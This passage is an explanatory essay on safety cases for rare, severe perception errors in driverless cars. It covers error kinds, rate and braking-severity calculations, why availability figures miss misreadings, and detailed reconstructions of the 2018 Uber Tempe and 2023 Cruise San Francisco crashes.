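# Safety cases for rare, severe perception errors in autonomous systems

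## What is a safety case, and what counts as a severe perception error?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, driverless train, drone or warehouse robot, senses its surroundings and acts on them without a human operator. Its perception system is the software that turns sensor signals into a description of what is nearby, and the machine's actions depend on that description. A perception error is a difference between the description and the actual surroundings. The description can be wrong about whether an object is present, what kind of object it is, where it is, how it is moving or what it means.

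Most perception errors are harmless, but a few can kill. A developer who wants to operate an autonomous system among people owes them some reason to think that deadly errors are rare enough. Developers usually provide this through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British rules for chemical plants required safety cases in the 1980s (Wagner and Carlan, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, 2024), and developers of autonomous vehicles have widely adopted them since 2020.

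### One scene, from sensor to steering

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second) in the right-hand lane of a freeway. Ahead, a road crew has closed that lane with a slanting row of cones.

The car's cameras record images, its lidar (a laser scanner) times the reflections of its pulses to build a cloud of points, and its radar measures distances and closing speeds. A cone far down the road takes up a small patch of the image and returns only a handful of laser points. In detection, a neural network searches each frame (one image or one lidar sweep) and outputs a box wherever an object probably stands. Classification gives each box a label such as cone, truck or pedestrian. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, so that forty boxes over four seconds become one stationary cone, and it retains an object that the detector misses for a frame or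 two. Prediction estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake affects the later stages unless one of them corrects it. Some newer systems train a single network to do most of this at once. The stages are still useful for describing what went wrong in such systems, but engineers may no longer be able to inspect them separately.

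In this scene, some part of the software has to infer the lane closure from the arrangement of the cones, because no single object indicates it.

On 18 May 2026, seven robotaxis run by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the failure to recognise the zone is a perception error. A car can also perceive a hazard correctly and respond wrongly. In another Waymo recall that spring, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), vehicles on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down without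 stopping.

### Five kinds of perception error

A perception system estimates whether each object exists, what class it belongs to, and its state, mainly its position and motion. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) sorts perception uncertainties into these three categories, which lead directly to four kinds of error.

A missed object is a real object that the perception system leaves out of its description of the world. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran published detectors on recorded drives. One detector, which combined lidar and camera data, failed to match a real vehicle almost exactly in the recording car's path for about 16 seconds.

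The opposite error is a phantom object. In the same work, a different system spent 19 seconds tracking a nonexistent car about 20 metres ahead. The system was running on recordings, so no car braked, but Kaul and colleagues calculate that a car responding to the phantom would have slowed by about 26 kilometres an hour. Slowing like that on a busy road endangers the vehicles behind.

In a wrong-class error, the system reports an object but labels it incorrectly. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Such a system may treat anything yellow as a road sign. The label matters because the system uses it to predict movement, so it may not expect a person labelled as a sign to step into the road.

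Misjudging an object's position or motion can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and will arrive in three seconds. If the tracker estimates its speed at 12 metres per second, the car will appear to be five seconds away, and a four-second turn will seem safe.

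Other catalogues divide perception errors into more categories. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, adds delayed recognition and blind regions that no sensor covers. These have much the same effect on the planner as missed objects and wrong positions, since an object in a blind region is missed and a late detection gives an out-of-date position.

The remaining kind of error is a context misreading, in which the system may locate and label every object correctly but misinterpret what they mean together. Koopman gives two cases that both involve a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and drive on. In the second, a construction worker is holding a portable sign, and the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign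 to "slow". A car that mistakes the second case for the first will pull out into a work zone against an explicit order. Clues that separate the two include a high-visibility vest, a pole whose foot stands on the road surface, and a map that shows no permanent sign there. No single clue is dependable, and the construction site itself may be out of sight round a corner.

Something similar has led to a crash. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer. An order to wait still applies when the officer who gave it is out of sight, but a bounding box around the officer doesn't represent that.

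The boundary between perception and reasoning is partly a convention here. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that combine vision with language, has one error category for overlooked cues such as pedestrian gestures and another, which it classes as inference, for decisions that rest on local evidence without the wider scene. The classification matters little as long as some test covers the case. Standard detection scores do not cover it, because they compare predicted boxes with labelled ones, and a detector that found every cone on 18 May would have scored perfectly. This kind of error can also occur without any part breaking, so the car's reliability (the probability of performing its specified function without failure for a given time) and its availability (the share of time in which it can deliver its service) might have looked excellent too.

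### What "rare" and "severe" measure

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car driving at speed in a closed lane is in a hazardous state even if the lane is empty, and harm can follow if a worker is standing behind the next truck. Severity is how bad the harm would be, from a dented door to a death. Exposure is how often, or for how long, the system is in situations where the hazard can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and in the car industry "safety" conventionally means the absence of unreasonable risk, as Koopman (2025) notes in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards concentrate on risk from specifically identified hazards. An unidentified hazard therefore adds to the real risk but not to the calculated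 risk.

To call an error rare is to state a rate, and a rate needs a unit. For the cone scene, with invented numbers, the chain might run like this:

crashes per mile = closures met per mile × misreadings per closure × crashes per misreading

If a car meets one closed lane every 1,000 miles, misreads one closure in 10,000, and crashes in one of every 50 misreadings, it crashes on average once every 500 million miles. Its misreading rate is one in 10,000 per encounter, or one in 10 million per mile. If the fleet moves to a city with five times as many closed lanes per mile, the rate per mile rises fivefold even though the software is no worse. Converting an hourly error rate to a rate per mile also depends on speed. One error per 1,000 hours is one per 60,000 miles on a freeway at 60 miles an hour, but one per 15,000 miles in town at 15 miles an hour.

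The frame is the most misleading unit for counting perception errors. A detector that runs at ten frames a second and misses a given car in one frame out of a hundred misses it every ten seconds on average, and the tracker bridges nearly all of those gaps. But misses are correlated, because whatever hides an object in one frame (glare, an odd shape, a colour absent from the training data) usually hides it in the next. If they were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be a negligible 1 in 10²⁰. The vehicle that went unmatched for 16 seconds in Kaul and colleagues' work came from data with ten annotated frames a second, so the detector missed it in about 160 consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues therefore define dangerous misperceptions as patterns over time, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the frames of a drive.

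"Severe" describes what an error could lead to. It says nothing about how large the error is. Ordinary detection scores, Kaul and colleagues observe, deduct the same amount for missing a parked car 50 metres off in the next lane as for missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Their alternative is to ask how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object in the car's path, the constant deceleration needed to stop in time is

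a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. At 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 50 metres away demands about 1.1 metres per second squared, a gentle slowing. At 10 metres it demands 7.1, which is emergency braking. The perception error is identical.

By this general measure, between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors in the two datasets fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for a critical error. Even the remainder overstates the danger of missed and phantom objects, because the collision check ignores lanes. In one of the datasets, roughly nine in ten of the missed cars that it rated critical were well off the car's path. However, the method scores only boxes, so it would not register a misread row of cones.

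An error can be severe even if it hurts no one. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event that happens to cause no harm is still a safety issue, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". For example, a car that drives through an empty work zone has made the same mistake as one that drives through an occupied zone.

### The parts of a safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, understandable and sound, and it must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a vehicle, the environment is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. Developers can narrow the domain when they cannot support a safety claim for all of it. While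 its flooding problem remained unsolved, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

A safety case is built from claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is material, such as test results, that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. In a small example from Koopman (2021), the claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres around them, and the evidence consists of tests, analysis and simulations. Most safety cases also record context, which defines what the claims are about, and assumptions, which the argument takes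 as given.

A fragment for the cone scene could read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

- Context: driverless operation on freeways at up to 65 miles an hour, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain.
- Claim 1: within this domain, entries into coned-off lanes add no more than the accepted level of risk.
- Argument for claim 1: a car enters a closed lane either because perception did not mark the lane as closed in time or because the planner chose a path into it regardless. Claims 2, 3 and 4 limit how often each happens and how fast the car is going if it does.
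- Claim 2: perception marks the lane as closed at least 150 metres before the first cone, in all but one of every 10,000 closures. Evidence: replays of recorded closures, and track tests in darkness and spray.
- Claim 3: the planner selects a path through a lane marked as closed only when every other path leads to a worse collision. Evidence: simulation and inspection of the planning software.
- Claim 4: where there are signs of a closure but perception cannot settle the matter, the car slows down. Evidence: tests with fallen, missing and badly spaced cones.
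- Claim 5: the closures in the tests resemble the closures that the car will meet. Evidence: comparison with road authorities' work permits and with the fleet's own logs.
- Assumptions: road crews set out cones according to the rules, and the sensors and brakes work as designed.

The 150 metres in claim 2 come from the braking formula. A vehicle travelling at 65 miles an hour can stop in that distance by braking at about 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of emergency braking. The "accepted level of risk" in claim 1 is the acceptance criterion, which somebody has to choose. Wagner and Carlan mention that it could be, for example, a maximum number of incidents per hour. Claim 4 resembles Waymo's software update of June 2026, which makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The assumption that the sensors work follows Salay and colleagues,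 who assume that everything outside the perception component operates as designed. They note that a developer could include a failure rate for the camera instead.

Wagner and Carlan say that arguments of this sort are usually inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Salay and colleagues adopt a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby that the inner steps of a safety case should be deductive, so that the upper claims must be true if the lower ones are, and that only the steps from evidence to a claim should be inductive. In the cone example, the step up to claim 1 could be made deductive by putting numbers on claims 3 and 4 and checking that the two routes into a closed lane are the only ones. The support for claims 2 and 5 will remain inductive, because however many closures the car has handled correctly, the next may differ from all of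 them in some respect that matters.

Waymo finished installing its June update by the end of that month. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. In a safety case like the fragment above, such events would count first against claim 5.

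## Can a system be available almost all the time and still misread its surroundings?

A driverless car can misread a closed lane and enter it while its computers are on, its sensors are sending data and its passenger is moving, so an operator's records would normally show the car as working. The misreading barely affects the usual performance figures because of how engineers calculate them.

### Reliability and availability

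The simplest model of reliability assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, λ per hour. The probability of running for t hours without one is then

R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. A car with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has a 99 per cent chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a failure. Its chance of running for the full 1,000 hours is only 37 per cent, a point that the Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007) makes about any equipment that follows this formula. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, the model suits the long middle stretch of a product's life, after the early defects and before parts wear out.

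Availability depends on how often a system fails and also on the mean time to repair (MTTR), the average time needed to restore service:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A car that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to restore is available 99.9 per cent of the time, and so is a car that fails every ten hours and recovers in 36 seconds. To calculate availability over a past period, Adams (2016), in the NASA note *Availability*, divides uptime by the total of uptime and downtime.

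The *availability* entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, divides time into an up state and a down state and excludes any time that belongs to neither. Time a system spends misreading its surroundings counts as uptime unless somebody notices the error and reclassifies that time.

### A fleet with five nines

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of driverless cars has 1,000,000 scheduled hours in a year and is out of service for 10 of them. Its availability is 99.999 per cent, or "five nines". During the same year its cars misread a scene twenty times, for ten seconds each time. An unusually strict auditor decides to count all twenty as downtime. That adds 200 seconds, or about 0.056 hours, and the availability becomes

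A = (1,000,000 − 10.056) / 1,000,000 = 99.99899%

The cars would have to misread 3,600 scenes to lose as much availability as they lose to ordinary outages. Yet in ten seconds at 65 miles an hour, a car travels 290 metres, far enough to pass the cones and reach the people working behind them. Availability weights each event by how long it lasts, regardless of its consequences.

The mean time between failures behaves differently because it depends on the number of events. If the ten hours consisted of five two-hour outages, the fleet failed about once every 200,000 hours. Adding the twenty misreadings reduces that to 40,000 hours. But the mean time to repair also falls, from two hours to 24 minutes, which looks like an improvement. A simple count also gives the same weight to a car that will not start in the depot as to one heading for a road crew.

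### Wrong output, delivered on time

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary many engineers use for such cases. In a halt failure, service stops, while in a content failure, the system delivers information that is on time but wrong. The paper also distinguishes signalled failures, which the system detects and announces, from unsignalled ones.

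If a perception computer crashes, the planning software can detect that no new descriptions are arriving and begin stopping the car. But if the perception system describes a closed lane as open, the descriptions keep arriving in the right format, and the planner acts on them. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger recalls that the car went through the cones and then sped up.

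Fleet operators usually use "outage" to mean that the service has stopped. Avizienis and colleagues define it more broadly, as any period of incorrect service, and define availability as readiness for correct service. By these definitions the twenty misreadings were outages and the auditor was right, but counting them changes the availability figure only in the sixth decimal place. Avizienis and colleagues grade failures by the duration of the outage for availability, and by the possibility of endangering human lives for safety.

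### When nothing has broken

Two cars can fail to recognise the same closed lane at night for different reasons. One has a cracked camera lens. The other has no faulty parts, but its developers trained it on very few night-time closures. The second car has a functional insufficiency, a design limit that produces unsafe behaviour even though nothing has broken.

The car industry has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electric and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning whether the design is adequate for its task when everything works. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 seminar, Troubitsyna,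 Alvarez and colleagues say that a system with integrity needs acceptably rare hazardous hardware failures, a low probability of dangerous design flaws, and suitability for its application; a hardware failure rate is evidence about only the first of these.

The formulas above fit the cracked lens well, because its repair time is the interval between the lens breaking and a technician replacing it. It is hard to say what would count as a repair for the functional insufficiency. The misreading ends after ten seconds because the car has left the construction zone, but the car will make the same mistake at the next one, and so would an identical replacement. Fixing the problem requires a new design. After the closed-lane incidents of 18 May 2026, Waymo took about six weeks to finish installing its software update, and more incidents followed in the autumn. The repair time could be counted as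 ten seconds, six weeks or longer, depending on what one thinks was broken.

The assumption of a constant failure rate also needs care. Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, notes that it suits failures caused mainly by random external stresses. Construction zones are external stresses, but cars in a fleet share their software, so the same conditions can make many of them fail at once. If closed-lane incidents occurred independently at an average of one a week, seven in one day would be expected less than once in four billion days. Waymo had seven on 18 May. Either the rate had jumped or the incidents were not independent, and in both cases an average over the previous months would have been a poor guide to that day.

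### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that engineers confuse reliability with safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she measures reliability against a system's specified requirements and defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

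Her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The engineers expected this noise, and the legs were working properly. But the software was programmed to treat such signals as touchdown, so it shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. Every component met its requirements. This was also a perception error, since the software registered a landing while the craft was still in the air.

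A system can be unsafe even when it is reliable as a whole, which the lander arguably was not. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. The plant fulfils its mission but violates a constraint on how it may do so. Similarly, a robotaxi's mission is to carry passengers, and staying out of closed lanes is a constraint. A car can complete every ride on time and still enter closed lanes on several of them.

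Systems that are safe but unreliable are more familiar. A fail-safe machine may break down often, as long as it always ends up in a harmless state. A delivery robot that halts in an empty yard whenever a sensor flickers is annoying but not dangerous. Improving one property can even worsen the other. Leveson points out that strengthening a pressure tank makes it rupture less often, but a rupture at the higher pressure may do more damage.

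*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which applies Leveson's argument to artificial intelligence, says that reliability was once a good proxy for safety because most accidents involved a component failing. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson says that when an action by a controller, whether a person or a computer, causes an accident, the most common reason is that the controller's model of the situation was wrong. She gives the example of a driver who does not see a pedestrian and so does not brake in time. This accident happens even though the brakes are reliable.

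### What if every dangerous misreading counts as a failure?

Reliability engineers can reasonably reply that the mathematics works with any definition of failure. If an analyst counts every hazardous misreading as a failure, a highly reliable system is one that rarely misreads its surroundings dangerously, and the two properties converge.

Several works describe safety in terms of reliability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably for the probability of safety-relevant failures, because both call for the same statistical reasoning. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines a vehicle failure as a collision, which makes the mean time between failures a measure of safety. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) restates reliability as a requirement that the average number of steps before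 the first "bad thing" exceed some number. This is weaker than what computer scientists call a safety property, which requires that the bad thing never happen. But no developer can promise that for a perception system on open roads, so a safety case has to argue about the rate of failure.

This reply is consistent with Leveson's column. She accepts that failure and hazard coincide when safety is a system's only goal, and an analyst who counts only hazardous events has in effect set the other goals aside. I would therefore not treat her distinction as proof that reliability methods cannot measure safety.

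The convergence takes extra work, because somebody has to define a correct interpretation and then find out when the system has departed from it.

Leveson observes that without requirements there can be no failures, since any behaviour is acceptable. A developer might specify that a lane is closed if at least five cones cross it, no more than 15 metres apart. If a passing truck then knocks two of them over and the gap grows to 40 metres, the software reports an open lane, as specified. By Leveson's definition the software has not failed. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is meant to do, so by their definition it has failed, and the specification is at fault. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

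The developer could instead require the software to report a lane as closed whenever the road crew has closed it. This requirement covers the fallen cones, but it refers to the crew's decision, which no sensor measures. Troubitsyna and colleagues call this a "semantic gap" between the engineer's understanding of a task and the features of the data that a trained network uses to make decisions. They consider it an open problem and suggest that, for many complex systems, only repeated rounds of validation and revised requirements might close it.

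Misreadings that do no harm are harder still to detect, because there is no collision to count. If a car passes through an empty work zone, its log may show an open lane and an uneventful drive, because the log records the car's own description of the scene. Finding the error takes a separate source of truth, such as a person reviewing the video or a list of road-work permits. Testers use the term "oracle" for a means of deciding whether behaviour was correct. If the invented fleet's oracle detects only four of the twenty misreadings, the mean time between them appears to be 250,000 hours instead of 50,000.

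Counting only collisions avoids the need for an oracle but ignores most of the perception errors that could warn of one. *MTBF Model for AVs* tries to use those errors by calculating how often they would lead to collisions, given how often the car meets a situation in which the error matters and how often something else masks it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes a related method that weights each perception failure by a criticality factor between 0 and 1, depending on where in the field of view it occurs. The review still maintains that a perception subsystem "can at best be reliable", because safety is a property of the whole vehicle.

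To calculate a dangerous failure rate, an analyst must define the hazardous misreadings, grade them by severity and find a way to detect them. The rate is a legitimate measure of safety, and most of the work behind it is deciding what to count. An ordinary reliability figure is compiled from breakdowns and service calls without that work, so it cannot replace a dangerous failure rate.

Leveson's column goes further and rejects probabilistic estimates of safety altogether. She writes that in hundreds of accident reports, virtually every system had a risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not occur. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because accident reports cover only systems that had accidents. Even an accurate estimate that an accident has a one-in-a-million chance will look wrong if the accident happens. Her objection that such assessments miss unforeseen interactions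 still holds, and it agrees with Koopman and Widen's point about unidentified hazards.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

A car that cannot determine whether a lane is closed can slow down or stop, trading some availability for safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures this tradeoff for a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether perception can be trusted. The "safety gain" is the improvement in safety from the monitor, and the "availability cost" is the performance lost because of it, including through false alarms.

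If the cars in the invented fleet had stopped for a minute at each of the twenty scenes, they would have added 20 minutes of downtime. This would have made the fleet safer but reduced its availability below the strict auditor's figure.

The exchange depends on having somewhere safe to stop. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that this condition differs from a safe state, because a vehicle in it may still exceed the accepted level of risk. For example, a car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway at night is in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

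*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In San Francisco, robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses and light rail. During a power cut, stationary cars forced human drivers to swerve around them. In Austin, a driverless car reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. These incidents show that stopping can endanger people, but not how often it does. A failure can also stop many cars at once. According to Gioino (2026), more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads.

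In such places the ability to keep driving is a safety property. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* explains that when a human supervises the car, a failed system can switch off and leave the driving to them. Without an attentive driver, the system must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps operating after a failure for long enough to reach a safe state. This requires redundant steering, brakes, sensors and control software.

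The relevant figure is then the probability that the system keeps working for the next minute or so. If a car needs 60 seconds to reach the hard shoulder and its backup system fails on average once every 1,000 hours, the formula for R(t) gives a chance of about 1 in 60,000 that the backup fails on the way. This assumes that the backup was working when it took over and that it can perceive its surroundings correctly. If the car is pulling over because its perception is in doubt, it may have to cross two lanes of traffic using the same perception.

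Leveson describes a similar conflict in an automated train, whose doors must stay closed unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Both rules protect passengers, and a designer has to decide which takes priority when the train is stuck in a tunnel and the software cannot determine whether there is a fire.

Even where availability matters for safety, the annual percentage is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't reflect where outages happen. Ten one-minute outages in fast traffic could kill people, yet they would reduce a fleet's availability less than ten hours of harmless outage in a depot.

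## How does a misreading turn into an injury?

Most misreadings hurt nobody, because the road happens to be clear or a later safeguard stops the vehicle. When somebody is hurt, investigators can sometimes use the vehicle's recordings to work out what it sensed, how its software interpreted the data and why the safeguards failed. Two crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise robotaxi, have public records detailed enough to trace events to fractions of a second.

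### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go.

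| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
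| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, although she is visible in the forward camera's video for only about the last two seconds. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. By the braking formula used earlier, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it could have stopped in time by slowing at about 3 metres per second squared, which is well short of emergency braking.

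The software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because of how it used the labels. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. It generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it could assign the same goal to a bicycle. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software used the goal for that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

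The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even with that label it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted a crossing from their speed if it had labelled them consistently. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Changing labels need not be dangerous in themselves. A simpler predictor that ignored the labels and extended the pedestrian's last few positions in a straight line would probably have predicted much sooner that she would enter the car's path. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber was assessing its own software on a crash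 it had already studied, so this is better evidence that the fault could be fixed than that the new software would cope with other unusual pedestrians.

### A second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for objects that weren't there. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

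After the one-second delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck her at 39 miles an hour.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour, which might have saved her life. But Uber limited how fast deceleration could build up, so the build-up would have taken most of the remaining time and the car would have hit her at somewhere between 30 and 35 miles an hour. Removing the delay alone would have helped much less than recognising her path two seconds sooner.

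### The safeguards behind Uber's software

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was one of two safeguards that did not depend on Uber's perception, but Uber's design switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own system and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the top speed for which the system's pedestrian function was designed, when the simulated braking began. Even so, the result suggests that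 Uber had disabled a useful safeguard. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving, so the incompatibility could be overcome.

The other safeguard was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People who watch a machine perform well for that long tend to stop watching closely, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

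The audible alert could sound only after the software had recognised the emergency, so it did not help the operator during the seconds when the software was wrong.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune reports that the test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and had cut its operators from two per car to one less than five months before the crash.

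The statement of probable cause does not mention the misclassification. The investigators expected a system under development to make such mistakes, and they faulted Uber for not managing the risk. A safety case that admits weak perception can therefore be acceptable if it shows what will catch the errors. Uber's safety case would have relied on one person's attention, which the company could check on video but rarely did.

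### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), commissioned two investigations after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted.

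A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

The Cruise car's perception was correct until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The car had classified and tracked both, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either would cross the car's own path. It did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other and one might then end up in the car's lane. Exponent counts this omission as a contributing factor.

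The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. In that time the Cruise car sped up from about 17.6 to 19.1 miles an hour, and it began to brake only 0.25 seconds before contact.

Exponent concludes that this second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. The conclusion about the human driver is more convincing than the one about the software. Exponent also calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just over two seconds after the Nissan's impact, would have been early enough to avoid her. A human driver might need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer already tracking both parties should need much less. The redacted pages may resolve the discrepancy.

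### The pull-over

The dragging began with an error about the woman's position. The car's collision detection system used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that supplied this data detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the adjacent lane. The track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the system recorded a side impact.

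For a side impact of this kind, the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there instead of making an emergency stop. The rule was meant to get the car out of traffic, but it becomes dangerous when a person is under the car.

A second check might still have kept the car in place, since it was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the location. The car set off again and reached 7.7 miles an hour.

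The left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. About 5.8 seconds after first contact, the system treated the accumulated difference as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the design allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

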